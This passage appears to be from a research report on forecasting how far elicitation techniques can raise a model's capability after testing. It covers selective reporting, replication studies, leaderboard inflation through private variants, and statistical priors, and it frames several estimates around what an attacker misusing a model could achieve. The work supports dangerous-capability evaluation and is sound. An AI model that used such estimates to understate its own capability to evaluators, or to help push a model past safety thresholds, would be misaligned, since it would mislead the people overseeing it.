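The last of these filters works through chance. Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) found that scores on mathematical reasoning tests are highly sensitive to random seeds, the settings used to generate answers, prompt format, hardware and software. Suppose a model's true success rate is 40% with any prompt, and a team tries ten prompts, each on a fresh set of 100 tasks. Chance alone will typically move each score by about 5 points, and the best of the ten will average about 47.5%. If the team reports only that prompt, it will on average report a false gain of seven or eight points. Testing the winning prompt on new tasks would expose the error, which is why the Medprompt team held back some exam questions.

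### Filters that make gains look too small

People usually stop working on a model long before they reach its limit. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) documents how quickly attention moves on at Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The site officially listed 47 of 243 public models as retired, but its organisers had cut the traffic of 205 models to almost nothing without announcing it. Of those 205, 64% were open-source or had publicly available weights, so anyone could have kept fine-tuning them. People can still improve a model after it leaves a leaderboard, but they lose a public place to record the improvement.

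Why people stopped working on a model affects how its record should be interpreted. If they stopped because a better model came out, the short record doesn't indicate how much headroom was left. If they stopped because their last ten ideas failed, the model was probably close to its limit for that kind of effort. Published sources rarely give the reason. Most statistical treatments of unfinished records assume something like the first case, so they can overestimate the headroom of models that people had exhausted.

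Other gains stay secret. A company may keep a good scaffold to itself because competitors would copy it, and a criminal has reason not to publish one. Nobody can estimate the number of such cases from the public record. Secret gains hardly affect an estimate of what amateurs could do, because amateurs can use only public techniques. But a forecast about a state, or about someone who steals a company's scaffold along with its model, should allow for them.

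Many published gains, including many of those Davidson and colleagues estimated, are also lower bounds. Davidson's team calculated each gain for the model size used in the paper that introduced the technique, and some techniques work better on larger models.

Researchers seldom publish tests of several techniques together, though someone trying to get the most out of a model would combine them. On HotpotQA, the gains from the scaffolds LATS and ReAct added up almost completely, although Lifland's team had expected LATS to make the older ReAct redundant. This is one test of one pair, but it suggests that a record of single techniques misses some of the possible gain.

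### The best technique and the average technique

Omitting failed techniques from the record does not distort a forecast of the best result that someone misusing a particular model could get on a particular task, because that person would also discard whatever fails. The average technique matters only to someone who has to commit to one without trying it first.

If an attacker tries ten unrelated techniques drawn from the invented distribution, the base-10 logarithm of the best gain will average 0.2 + 0.4 × 1.54, or about 0.82. That is a gain of 6.5 times, more than the misleading published average of 5.4. Ten variations on one idea may be equivalent to only about three unrelated attempts, which would reduce the expected best gain to 3.5 times. In either case, correcting the published figure to 1.6 would badly understate what the attacker could do.

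Leaving out the models and tasks on which nothing worked is an error, because nothing may work on the next model either. Suppose, in another invented example, that researchers try every technique they know on ten combinations of model and test, and the best gains in log-odds are 0, 0, 0, 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.7, 0.9, 1.5 and 2.2. If they publish only the six combinations where something helped, the median published gain is 0.8, while the median for all ten is 0.3. A model that scores 40% needs a gain of 0.81 to reach 60%. Three of the ten combinations gained that much, but a reader who saw only the six published cases would estimate the chance at one in two.

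A forecaster should therefore record the best gain anyone achieved for each model and test, entering a zero where people tried and found none. Papers can then omit failed prompts without distorting the record, but omitting the tests on which a method failed still distorts it, unless another method worked on those tests.

Lucky runs inflate the estimate even when the goal is to measure the best technique. If a prompt with a true success rate of 40% happens to score 47.5%, an attacker who adopts it will still succeed on 40% of new tasks.

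### What happens when people re-run published techniques

The most direct evidence on AI comes from repeating experiments. In *A Looming Replication Crisis in Evaluating Behavior in Language Models?*, Vaugrante, Niepert and Hagendorff (2024) tested four prompting techniques that earlier papers had reported to improve answers. They used six models, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus, and 150 hand-checked questions from each of five reasoning tests.

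"Let's think step by step" made no difference to average accuracy. Its largest gain on any one test, pooled across all six models, was 2.8 points, which was not statistically significant. Telling the model to answer as an expert added 1 point on average. Repeating the question produced significant gains for the two Llama 3 models but not for the others, though its inventors had reported that it worked on GPT-3.5.

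Selective reporting is not the only explanation. The techniques' inventors mostly used older models, and recent models often write out their reasoning without being asked. GPT-4o's answers averaged 531 characters without an instruction to reason and 931 with one. Three of the five tests also depend largely on general knowledge, where Sprague and colleagues found that written-out reasoning adds almost nothing. However, Vaugrante's team found few significant gains even with GPT-3.5, which often does not reason unless prompted. *Prompt Engineering Techniques for Language Model Reasoning Lack Replicability* (Vaugrante, Niepert and Hagendorff, 2025), a later version of the study, added the older models Vicuna and BLOOM and again found few significant gains.

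With 150 questions, a single model's score has to change by about 10 points before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. Llama 3 70B's 8.7-point gain from step-by-step reasoning on CommonsenseQA was not statistically significant, but its 11.3-point loss on StrategyQA was. Averages over thousands of answers are much more reliable, but they describe the typical case, and a forecast of headroom also has to account for unusual ones.

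The clearest case of selective reporting is EmotionPrompting, which adds a phrase such as "This is very important to my career" to the question. Its inventors claimed a relative improvement of 115%. Vaugrante and colleagues found from the inventors' own results that the paper had emphasised the best of its 11 phrases. Averaged over all 11, the improvement was 4.4% on BIG-Bench, one of the test collections used, and 2.6% across all the collections.

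The average over phrases underestimates headroom, since an attacker would use the best one. The 115% is probably an overestimate, because the best result among 11 phrases on a small set of tasks is partly luck. Vaugrante's own experiment does not resolve this, because it chose a phrase at random for each question and so measured the average again. A forecaster would need to choose the best phrase on some questions and score it on others.

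### Hidden attempts on a public leaderboard

Leaderboards have the same problem when companies can test in private. Singh and colleagues counted Meta testing 27 private versions of a model on Chatbot Arena shortly before releasing Llama 4. To see what a company might gain from this, they entered two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B without telling the organisers. One copy scored 1052 and the other 1069, with four other models ranked between them. The margins of error were about 20 points, so the gap is ordinary noise, but a company that could keep the higher score and withdraw the lower one would get a higher ranking from it. Two slightly different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

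How much a company gains from many private entries is less certain. Singh's team simulated the gain, but their paper reports about 100 points from 10 versions in one place and about 50 points from 20 versions in another. LMArena, which runs the site, replies in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the numbers behind the 100-point claim are unrelated to Chatbot Arena. The paper acknowledges that several of Singh's team work for Cohere, whose models compete on the leaderboard. The experiment with identical copies does not depend on the simulation, though it involves only one pair.

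LMArena says it publishes only the score of the model a company releases, so that companies can't report just their highest score. The blogger Simon Willison objects that a company can submit dozens of versions and release whichever scored best, while the other scores stay hidden.

Private testing inflates a model's score at release, so gains measured from that score look smaller, and so does the model's headroom. It can also break the rule that the release score and the later score must come from the same model. Singh's team found no guarantee that the version on the leaderboard is the one the company sells.

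### Evidence from psychology

Psychologists have measured this distortion more thoroughly than AI researchers have. A meta-analysis combines published studies of one effect, so it inherits any bias in them. In a multi-laboratory replication, many teams run the same experiment to a plan registered in advance and publish the outcome whatever it is. Kvarven, Strømland and Johannesson (2019) compared the two methods in *Comparing meta-analyses and preregistered multiple-laboratory replication projects*. According to Kvarven's summary, the estimates differed significantly on 12 of the 15 topics they found with both kinds of evidence. The effects in the meta-analyses were on average almost three times as large as those in the replications. Three statistical corrections for bias barely narrowed the gap.

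Dividing every published gain by three would be a mistake. Lewis, Mathur and colleagues (2022), in *The puzzling relationship between multi-laboratory replications and meta-analyses of the published literature*, reanalysed the same data and found a correlation of 0.72 between the meta-analyses' estimates and the replications', so the published studies did contain information about which effects were large. They then excluded every significant result in the expected direction, as if all of those had been published only because of bias. The estimate from the remaining studies was still larger than the replication's in 62% of the 13 meta-analyses where this calculation made sense.

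Lewis's team suspects that some of the gap arises because researchers who study an effect tailor their materials to the people they test, while a multi-laboratory project uses the same materials everywhere. In one replication, Lewis and a colleague first measured an effect of 0.17, against 1.49 in the original study. They then removed small differences between their method and the original over several attempts, and the effect rose to 0.71.

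Using the same prompt for every model may understate what someone could get by adapting the prompt to a particular model, so Vaugrante's averages may be too low, just as the inventors' claims may be too high.

*Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026), the largest recent set of replications, covers a wider field, with new tests of 274 claims from 164 papers. About half of the papers replicated by the usual test of significance, and the median effect, measured as a correlation, fell from 0.25 to 0.10. None of these ratios carries over directly to AI, where repeating a run of a language model is cheaper than repeating an experiment on people and researchers can test many more questions. But they do show that a literature can contain large errors even when individual studies are reported accurately.

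### Selection models

Statisticians have tried to reconstruct the missing results from the published ones. Hedges (1992), in *Modeling Publication Selection Effects in Meta-Analysis*, assumes that the chance of publication depends on a study's p-value, which is the probability of a result at least that extreme if there were no real effect. The chance changes in steps, for example at p = 0.025. If f(y) is the distribution of results before any selection and w is the chance of publication, the published results follow

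g(y) = w(p) × f(y) / W

where W is the average of w over all results. The method estimates w at the same time as the mean and spread of f. *Adjusting for Publication Bias in Meta-Analysis*, a large simulation study, found that two newer alternatives, p-curve and p-uniform, did reasonably well but not as well as Hedges's original approach.

Estimating selective reporting takes a lot of data. In a worked example with ten studies, Viechtbauer (2020) estimated that studies with the least favourable p-values were 0.09 times as likely to appear as those with the most favourable. Only one study fell in the least favourable group, and the confidence interval ran from 0 to 0.45. The documented record of elicitation gains is about as small, and many of its sources report no p-values. Publication of a paper on a new technique probably depends more on beating the previous best score than on statistical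 significance, so the steps would have to apply to the size of the gain instead of the p-value.

Selection models also depend on an assumption about the shape of f, usually that it is normal. In the invented example, the published gains could come from the distribution described above, with a typical gain of 1.6 times, or from one with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.46, in which the typical technique does nothing. With the same cut-off at 0.5, the published gains average 0.73 in both cases, and their standard deviations are 0.19 and 0.20. Telling the two apart would take thousands of published cases, even if we knew that the cut-off and the normal shape were right, and a handful of unpublished failures would be more informative.

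If the record is too small for estimating the amount of selection, forecasters can assume several amounts and compare the results, as *Publication Bias in Research Synthesis* proposes for small sets of studies. If a failure is half as likely to appear as a success, each published failure should count twice. The four dated gains (0, 8.8, 36.2 and 66 points) have a median of 22.5. Counting the zero twice lowers the median to 8.8, and counting it five times lowers it to 0. The share of gains above 30 points falls less, from a half to a quarter with the heaviest weighting. The zero, from the automatic prompt search, was itself published as a success, so its weight is a guess. These calculations don't correct the record, but they show that the median depends almost entirely on how many failures went unreported.

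Replications offer a firmer basis for measuring selective reporting. *Identification of and correction for publication bias* (Andrews and Kasy, 2017) shows how to estimate the chance of publication, either from systematic replications or from the spread of results across published studies, and then how to correct individual estimates. Without selection, a replication would find a larger effect than the original about half the time. In the 2026 replications, the new effect was smaller for 80% of the papers, which is the kind of imbalance that selection would produce. This comparison works only if the replication measures the same thing as the original, and Lewis's results show how easily small changes undermine that. In AI, that means testing the same version of the model with the same prompt, questions and marking.

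### Registers and panels

Failures are easier to record when they happen than to infer afterwards. Singh and colleagues ask Chatbot Arena to publish every score permanently, including those of private versions, and to set a public limit on private tests, such as three versions per company at a time. A register of elicitation attempts could work similarly. Before starting, a team would enter the model, test, planned techniques and budget. Afterwards, it would report the outcome whether or not the score rose. For tests of dangerous skills, the entry could give the score but omit the method.

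A register of attempts covers only the people who use it. Companies might join if a regulator or a customer insisted, but criminals would not, and a team could still try an idea informally and register it only once it looked promising. A register also gives no information about models that nobody chooses to work on. It would help a forecaster mainly by recording the attempts that produced no gain and the effort spent on each.

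To cover neglected models, researchers could choose a fixed panel of models and tests in advance. They would then re-test every model, say every six months, with the best techniques available at the time, however unpromising an old model looked. Lifland and colleagues suggest something similar, with experiments that hold the original models fixed and run every combination of techniques on every test. They think this would be conceptually simple because much of the code is already public. Repeated scores for the same models would show how fast gains arrive and whether they tail off, which the present record cannot show.

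A panel needs models that stay available. Companies withdraw or replace the models they host, so most of the panel would be models with publicly available weights, which may respond to elicitation differently from a company's best system. The panel's staff also need to be as good at elicitation as the people the forecast is about. If they are worse, they will record no gain where a more capable team would have found one.

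Researchers could get the first results without waiting years by running today's techniques on open models from 2023 and comparing the scores with what testers could have achieved at the time. But many of today's techniques owe their success to the same public tests that a panel would use, so some of the gain would come from years of practice on those questions. New questions of the same kind that no one had used to develop a technique would avoid this, but testers would have to rerun the old techniques on them to get a starting score.

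## How is a prior distribution built from the cases?

The closest thing to an existing method is a working paper for SaferAI, which Lifland and colleagues posted in March 2024 to get feedback. They studied how much more a model can do some years after its weights leak or its developer publishes them, as other people keep adding enhancements. They roughly estimated that the compute-equivalent gain grows tenfold each year. To get this number, they multiplied published gains together with a discount for overlap, and they asked readers not to take it too seriously.

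### Multiplying gains with a discount

Lifland and colleagues first marked down each technique's published gain to a guess at its value on an "average task". They then grouped the techniques by type and combined the gains within each group. A technique that does the same job as an earlier one should add nothing, while an unrelated one should multiply the total by its full gain. So they gave each technique a "composability" exponent, usually between 0 and 1, and raised the smaller of the two numbers to that power. Solved examples in the prompt counted as a gain of 26, for instance, and written-out reasoning as a gain of 3 with an exponent of 0.5:

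26 × 3^0.5 ≈ 45

By October 2023 the totals were 169 for better fine-tuning data, 161 for choosing between answers, 45 for prompting, 44 for scaffolding and 16 for tools. To combine the groups, Lifland's team ranked them from the largest, C₀, to the smallest, C₄, and discounted each one more heavily than the one before:

Total = C₀ × C₁^M × C₂^(M²) × C₃^(M³) × C₄^(M⁴)

They set M at 0.6, which gives

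169 × 161^0.6 × 45^0.36 × 44^0.216 × 16^0.13 ≈ 45,000, or about 10^4.7

In May 2020, the only technique on their list was solved examples, with a gain of 26, or 10^1.4. The rise from 10^1.4 to 10^4.7 in about three and a half years is close to their slope of one order of magnitude a year.

The results depend almost entirely on M. The table gives their slope for each value of M they thought defensible, and the total the formula produces from the same five numbers.

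| M | Total gain by October 2023 | Slope (orders of magnitude a year) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1,200 | 0.6 |
| 0.45 | 5,700 | 0.8 |
| 0.6 | 45,000 | 1.0 |
| 0.8 | 2.4 million | 1.6 |

The total changes about 2,000-fold between the top and bottom rows. Lifland's team chose 0.6 by weighing general considerations and checking whether a few combinations were plausible. They actually measured overlap only once, for LATS with ReAct on HotpotQA. The separate gains were about 400 and 4, which multiply to 1,600, and the combined gain was about 1,850. If that pair were typical, M would be slightly above 1.

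### Why the total is too high

Lifland's team thought enhancements could not improve GPT-2 by a factor of 10^4 in competitive programming, but the total here is 10^4.7. The two don't strictly conflict, because the total is for an average task and an unspecified model. But the formula doesn't depend on the model or the task, so it would also give 45,000 for GPT-2.

Different techniques can fix the same failures. A calculator and a verifier can both correct a model's arithmetic slip on a maths problem, so whichever is added second gains nothing on that problem. As the score rises, fewer failures remain for the next technique to fix. A fixed exponent doesn't account for this, so the total keeps growing with every paper.

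Errors in the inputs multiply too. The running total for fine-tuning data jumps from 30 to 134, without explanation in their table, at a technique that Lifland's team gave a composability of zero. If the total had stayed at 30 at that step, it would have ended at 38 instead of 169, and the grand total would have been about 19,000.

Avoiding all this is easier than correcting for it. If the record holds only the best gain on each pair of model and test, the people who achieved that gain had already combined whatever worked, so the data already account for the overlap and the forecaster needs no M.

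### Twelve invented cases

Suppose a forecaster has such a record for twelve pairs of model and test, each with its best gain after one year on a similar budget. As multiples of training compute, the unit that Lifland's team used, the gains are

1.3, 1.6, 2, 2, 2.5, 3.2, 5, 8, 8, 13, 16 and 63.

Every step below also works with gains in log-odds, which are usually the better unit. The average gain is a factor of about 10, but half of that comes from the single case of 63. Base-10 logarithms reduce its influence. The logarithms run from 0.1 to 1.8, with a mean of 0.7 and a standard deviation of 0.5, so the typical gain is 10^0.7, or a factor of about 5. A bell curve over the logarithms also becomes lopsided when converted back into multiples, and headroom is probably lopsided too.

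If the mean and standard deviation were exactly right, the 90% quantile would be 0.7 + 1.28 × 0.5 = 1.34, or 22 times. But they come from only twelve cases. The predictive distribution allows for this with the formula

quantile = mean + t × s × √(1 + 1/n)

where s is the standard deviation and n the number of cases. The value of t comes from Student's t distribution, which resembles the bell curve but has fatter tails when n is small. For twelve cases, t is 1.363 at the 90% quantile and 2.718 at the 99% quantile:

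90%: 0.7 + 1.363 × 0.5 × 1.041 ≈ 1.41, or 26 times
99%: 0.7 + 2.718 × 0.5 × 1.041 ≈ 2.11, or 130 times

Without the correction for the small number of cases, the 99% quantile would be 73 times. The correction nearly doubles it but barely changes the 90% quantile.

### Models that gained nothing

Some attempts at elicitation add nothing, as in METR's comparisons of scaffolds. A gain of zero is a factor of 1, whose logarithm is 0, so the forecaster can add these cases to the twelve unless they form a separate cluster. In that case, a single bell curve would fit the two groups poorly.

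Estimating the chance of no gain separately works better. Suppose three more models gained nothing, making fifteen in all. A simple estimate adds one to the count of zeros and two to the total, which avoids claiming certainty from few cases and gives 4/17, or 24%. The other 76% goes to the curve for the twelve positive gains. The median falls from 5 times to about 3, while the 99% quantile falls only from 130 to about 110. Leaving out the failures therefore causes a larger proportional error for the typical model than for the extreme one.

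The curve also gives about a 10% chance of a logarithm below zero. Since losses count as zero, this brings the total chance of no gain to about 31%.

### Gains that are only lower bounds

Most of the gains in the survey by Davidson and colleagues are lower bounds, and treating them as exact makes the prior too low. Dropping these lower bounds is often worse, because a large gain is more likely than a small one to lift a model above every available comparison model.

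Statisticians handle such censored cases by changing what each one contributes to the fit. Let μ and σ be the mean and standard deviation of the curve. An exact gain g contributes the height of the curve at g, and a lower bound c contributes the share of the curve above c:

exact gain: φ((g − μ) / σ) / σ
lower bound: 1 − Φ((c − μ) / σ)

The forecaster then chooses the μ and σ that maximize the product of all the contributions. If four of the twelve gains (5, one of the 8s, 13 and 16) are lower bounds, the best-fitting mean rises from 0.7 to about 0.86 and the standard deviation from 0.5 to about 0.66. The 90% quantile rises from 26 times to about 60 times, and the 99% quantile from 130 times to about 540 times.

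These figures are too high if people stopped because they had run out of ideas. A gain measured after six months is also only a lower bound on one-year headroom, while a gain measured after a full year counts as complete, even if the model improved again later.

### Techniques, models and tests

So far, all twelve cases have counted equally. Suppose that three of them, with gains of 5, 13 and 63 times, came from security tests, and that the new model also faces a security test. The average base-10 logarithm of these three gains is 1.2, which corresponds to a gain of about 16 times. The average for all twelve cases is 0.7, or about 5 times. Using only the three security cases relies on very little data, but using all twelve ignores a difference that may be real.

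A hierarchical model takes a position between them. It treats each gain as a sum,

gain = overall mean + technique + model + test + remainder

and assumes that the effects of different techniques come from one distribution, those of different models from another, and so on. It estimates the width of each distribution along with everything else. If the kind of test matters, with a standard deviation of 0.3 between kinds and 0.4 within a kind, the weight on the three security cases' own average is

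0.3² / (0.3² + 0.4²/3) ≈ 0.63

and the estimate for security is 0.7 + 0.63 × (1.2 − 0.7) ≈ 1.01, or about 10 times. With only one security case the weight would be 0.36. This is the rule that Kahneman and Tversky gave the publisher, with the correlation replaced by a weight calculated from the data.

Pooling also reduces the harm from noisy scores. *Statistical Uncertainty Quantification for Aggregate Performance Metrics in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2025) compares two simulated models on three tests, one of which has few questions. The usual method missed a real difference between the models, while a hierarchical method reduced the noise from the short test. Researchers can also check whether to pool. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), a trial with five tasks, fitted models that kept the tasks separate and models that pooled them, then selected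 a pooled one based on how well each predicted observations left out of the fit.

Elicitation records can be very noisy. Lifland's team found four published scores for plain GPT-4 on the programming test HumanEval: 67%, 80%, 82% and 87%. The scaffold Reflexion later reached 91% with GPT-4, a gain of 1.61 in log-odds over the lowest baseline and 0.41 over the highest. A forecaster who treats one of these scores as exact will mistake differences between laboratories for differences between models. The statistical model needs an error term for each score, and its width should be estimated from repeated measurements like these.

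Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, fitted a large statistical model of this kind to 29,923 agent runs, covering 54 AI models and 13 scaffolds on nine tests. They split the log-odds of solving a task into parts for the test, the task, the AI model, the scaffold and their combinations. Because they aimed to rank AI models, they treated an advantage that depended on the scaffold as noise, but a headroom forecaster wants to estimate that advantage.

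No test in their data had more than three scaffolds, and six of the nine had only two. On the web-browsing test Online-Mind2Web, they estimated the agreement between two scaffolds' rankings of models at 0.15, where 1 is full agreement, with a 95% interval from almost 0 to 0.58. They calculated that even an unlimited number of similar tasks would raise the reliability of the rankings by at most 0.10, because the uncertainty came from having so few scaffolds. They warn that hierarchical priors still produce an estimate when data are this thin, but cannot replace the missing comparisons.

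Hardy and colleagues also found, with 84% probability, that success on individual tasks varied more with the scaffold than with the model. A new scaffold can solve tasks that the old one missed and fail others that it solved, leaving the total score unchanged. A prior built on total scores counts this as zero gain, so it is too low for someone who needs one of the newly solved tasks.

The model term can also include how capable the model is. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) collects scores on software repair tasks for the same models in different scaffolds. Scores range from 23.2% to 38.8% for GPT-4o, 33.6% to 53.6% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and 73.2% to 77.6% for Claude Opus 4 and 4.5 together. In log-odds, these ranges span 0.74, 0.83 and 0.24, so the gap narrowed for the strongest models even after allowing for their high scores. But *Harness Leverage Across Model Size*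 (2026) cites a comparison of ten models in which scaffold gains shrank with capability on bug-fixing tests and grew on open-ended work in code repositories. The prior should therefore let the effect of capability differ between kinds of test. A dozen cases are too few to estimate so many terms, so most forecasters will have to keep one or two and assume a plausible spread for the rest.

### Cases that share a model

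Twelve cases give less information if several come from the same model. *What Will Post-Training Fix?* (Duan, 2026) compared eighteen post-training runs on two small maths models. Agreement between separate groups of runs on one base model, about which rarely solved problems improved, implied a correlation of about 0.9. Between the two base models, the correlation was only 0.25. For a forecast about a third model, the eighteen runs are therefore closer to two cases than to eighteen. Duan measured which problems improved, not the total gain, so the correlation between total gains could be different.

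A standard approximation for the number of independent cases is

effective n = n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

where m is the number of cases per model and ρ is the correlation between cases from the same model. Twelve cases from four models with a correlation of 0.5 are worth 12 / (1 + 2 × 0.5) = 6. With n = 6 in the predictive formula and the same mean and standard deviation, the 90% quantile rises from 26 times to 31 and the 99% quantile from 130 to about 330.

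Grouping the cases by model solves only part of the problem. *When Do LLM-Elicited Priors Help?* (2026) simulates pooling several estimates from each of a few biased sources. Intervals that should have contained the truth 90% of the time did so 70% of the time with one estimate per source and 33% with ten, because the extra estimates made the pool more confident without removing the bias. A hierarchical pool given the true spread between sources stayed at 90%, but one that had to estimate the spread from only two sources fell from 86% to 68%. The documented cases have the same weakness, because they draw heavily on GPT-3 and its relatives.

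### Borrowing from past clinical trials

Medical researchers face a similar problem when they use data from old trials so that a new trial needs fewer control patients, those who do not receive the treatment under study. They fit a hierarchical model to the old control groups and derive from it a predictive distribution for the new group, called a meta-analytic-predictive prior. The method assumes that the new group is exchangeable with the old ones, meaning that researchers have no reason in advance to expect it to differ from them in a particular direction.

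A prior built from past trials carries much less information than the number of patients in them suggests. In *Summarizing historical information on controls in clinical trials* (2010), 930 patients from eleven fairly similar trials provided about as much information as 90 new patients, and 363 patients from four more varied trials provided about as much as 20. However many past patients there are, the equivalent number of new patients cannot exceed the variance within trials divided by the variance between them.

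The same ceiling applies to headroom. For a model that solves about half of its tasks, one task carries a variance of 1 / (0.5 × 0.5) = 4 in log-odds. The eight documented gains converted to log-odds earlier have a standard deviation of 1.14, or a variance of 1.3. If all that spread reflects real differences, even an unlimited record of such cases would be worth 4 / 1.3, or about three tasks. Testers who can try a known technique on the new model should do so, because a few tasks will tell them more than the history. The prior is for techniques that they cannot try, including those nobody has invented. (A narrower class of cases would have less spread and be worth somewhat more.)

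Exchangeability fails if the new model is unlike the old ones, as the first reasoning models were in 2024. Schmidli, Gsteiger and colleagues (2014), in *Robust meta-analytic-predictive priors in clinical trials with historical control information*, protect against this by mixing in a vague distribution:

prior = (1 − w) × (distribution from past cases) + w × (vague distribution)

*Selection Bias in Hybrid Randomized Controlled Trials Using External Controls* describes w as the probability that the old data conflict with the new trial. The forecaster trusts the record completely at w = 0 and ignores it at w = 1.

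Suppose the forecaster with twelve cases sets w at 10% and spreads the vague part evenly, on the log scale, between no gain and 10,000 times. The 90% quantile rises from 26 times to 46, and the chance of a gain above 100 times rises from 1.5% to 6.3%. The vague part supplies about 79% of that 6.3%, so if testers do find a gain above 100 times, the forecaster's belief that the new model is unlike the old ones should rise from 10% to about 79%. Without the vague part, the forecaster would have put the result down to bad luck and kept predicting from the old cases.

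The choice of w is hard to justify from data. *Multivariate Bayesian Dynamic Borrowing for Repeated Measures Data* notes that w should in principle express a belief, but that trial designers often choose it to keep the false positive rate acceptable. Headroom forecasters have no such rate to aim for, so they have to choose w by judging how new the model is. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) describes SaferAI's later risk framework as relying on expert panels, language models that stand in for experts, and random simulation to carry the uncertainty through.

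### The tail

The 99% quantile is sensitive to single cases. Minerva's gain on MATH was at least 67 times by direct comparison and 1,700 times by extrapolation. Adding Minerva to the twelve cases puts the 99% quantile at about 240 times if the gain is entered as 67, and about 1,800 times if it is entered as 1,700. The median varies only between 6 and 8 times.

Each row of the table below the second changes one assumption in the second row and leaves the rest alone.

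| Assumption | Median | 90% quantile | 99% quantile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twelve cases, mean and spread taken as exact | 5× | 22× | 73× |
| Twelve cases, mean and spread estimated | 5× | 26× | 130× |
| Three more models with no gain | 3× | 21× | 110× |
| Four of the twelve gains are lower bounds | 7× | 60× | 540× |
| Twelve cases worth only six | 5× | 31× | 330× |
| 10% weight on a vague distribution | 6× | 46× | 4,000× |
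| Minerva added at 67× | 6× | 39× | 240× |
| Minerva added at 1,700× | 8× | 120× | 1,800× |

The median stays between 3 and 8 times in every row, and the 90% quantile varies about sixfold. The 99% quantile runs from 73 to 4,000, so it mostly reflects the forecaster's assumptions. In the row with the vague distribution, lowering the limit from 10,000 times to 1,000 would reduce the 99% quantile from 4,000 to about 540.

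More careful fitting cannot fix this, because twelve independent cases have only an 11% chance of including even one above the true 99% quantile. A forecaster would need about 300 cases to have a 95% chance of seeing one. The shape of the curve that far out is therefore an assumption. Suppose two forecasters agree that the 90% quantile is 26 times. If one assumes that the chance of exceeding a larger gain falls in inverse proportion to the gain, their 99% quantile is 260 times. If the other assumes that it falls in inverse proportion to the square root of the gain, theirs is 2,600 times. Both curves fit the twelve cases about equally well.

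How much the tail matters depends on how far the model is from the threshold. On the S-shaped curve for HumanEval, a tenfold gain in compute adds about 1.2 to the log-odds. The median gain of 5 times would therefore take a model from 40% to 60%, the threshold in the running example. A gain of 130 times would take it to 89%, and one of 1,800 times to 97%. The disputed part of the tail hardly matters for this model, because its chance of crossing the threshold is about one in two under either curve.

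A model that scores 5% would need a gain of about 750 times to reach 60%. The chance of that is below 0.1% in the second row of the table and about 2% in the last row. Testers are most tempted to stop when a model scores far below the threshold, which is where the estimated chance depends almost entirely on the tail. The forecaster should then report the range of probabilities across several tails, not one number from a preferred curve.

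### Time and budget

The twelve gains all refer to one year and one budget. Headroom H(b, t) grows with both, and the record holds more evidence about the effect of the budget.

Lifland's team collected results for code-davinci-002, an OpenAI model for writing code. It solved 47.0% of HumanEval with one attempt per problem, 74.9% with ten and 92.1% with a hundred. Each tenfold increase added 1.2 to 1.4 in log-odds, with no sign of levelling off. But these scores count a problem as solved if any attempt works, so they apply to someone who can recognise a correct answer. CodeT, a scaffold in which the model writes its own tests and uses them to pick one answer, scored 65.8% with roughly the same hundredfold increase in computing. For an actor who cannot check the answers, the larger budget therefore added less than a third as much in log-odds. The forecaster has to decide how easily the relevant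 actor can tell success from failure before choosing an effect for the budget.

Budgets may also matter more for recent models. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which grades companies' safety policies, argues that enhancements help reasoning models more because extra computing at the time of use often improves their answers. A budget effect estimated from older models may therefore be too small for recent ones.

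Evidence about time is much weaker. Gundlach, Brown and colleagues studied how scaffolds affect scores and concluded that they lacked the data over time to say how much scaffolds had improved or could still improve. Lifland's team fitted a straight line on the log scale, but expected diminishing returns on any one model over longer periods. They suspected that this would not show in their data, because researchers keep moving to techniques that suit newer and larger models. Rising spending on enhancements also raised their slope, while techniques they had missed lowered it, and they guessed that the two effects roughly cancelled. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) cites an informal estimate by Anthropic that enhancements currently add a factor of 3 a year, or half an order of magnitude, but that figure describes progress across successive models, not gains on one fixed model.

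The choice between a straight line and a flattening one soon affects the forecast more than any other choice. In the invented example of selective reporting, an attacker who tried ten unrelated techniques could expect a best gain of about 6.5 times. If the attacker tries ten more from the same pool every year, the best gain after three years is about 10 times. A straight line through the same first year gives 6.5³, or about 270 times.

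Real progress probably lies between the two, because researchers exhaust some ideas and invent others. A forecast for one or two years can use the documented lags. Beyond that, there are no cases to check the choice of growth curve against, so the forecaster should either give results for both curves or set t no later than 20 months, the longest lag in the record.

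## Would such a prior have predicted the gains that came later?

Researchers can test such a prior by building one from only the evidence available in early 2024 and comparing its forecast with the gains made in the more than two years since. Nobody can yet check a headroom forecast for a model released this year.

### How to test a prior

The person running the test picks a past date, sets aside every case that became public after it, and builds the prior from the rest. They write down the prior's intervals, such as the range that should contain 80% of future gains. They then collect the gains that people made after that date, including gains of zero, and count how many fall inside the range. If the prior is well calibrated, about 80% will.

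The count should appear with the width of the range, because a range from no gain to a perfect score contains every gain. Gains above the range should be counted separately from gains below it, because only gains above it would have led testers to stop too early.

A small test gives only weak evidence about the prior. Even if the 80% ranges are exactly right, there is a 12% chance that six or fewer of ten independent later gains fall inside them. If the ranges really contain only 60% of gains, there is a 38% chance that seven or more of the ten do, and the prior looks fine. Hindsight can also bias the test, because anyone who builds a 2024 prior today knows how 2025 went and can choose the cases, the unit or the curve to fit it without meaning to.

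No one appears to have published a test of this kind for headroom. Pimpale and colleagues came closest. They sorted 38 models into four groups by release date, fitted six forecasting methods to the oldest group, and predicted the next group's test scores, then repeated this with the oldest two and oldest three groups. The best method used release date to predict a general capability score, then used that to predict the score on a particular test. Its typical error for the leading models was about 8 percentage points, against 12.5 for a forecast straight from the release date. But these forecasts were for new models, and headroom concerns further gains by old ones. An average error also doesn't show how often the truth falls outside a stated range.

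Duan tested a narrower prediction, namely which maths problems two small models would get better at during post-training. Signals available before post-training, such as how often the model or a larger one solved a problem, accounted for only 30% of the predictable variation for one model and 24% for the other. The gains of a single model already trained in a different way predicted the gains of a new run better than all those signals combined. If the same holds for overall scores, one earlier attempt at post-training the same base model would help a forecaster more than any amount of description of that model.

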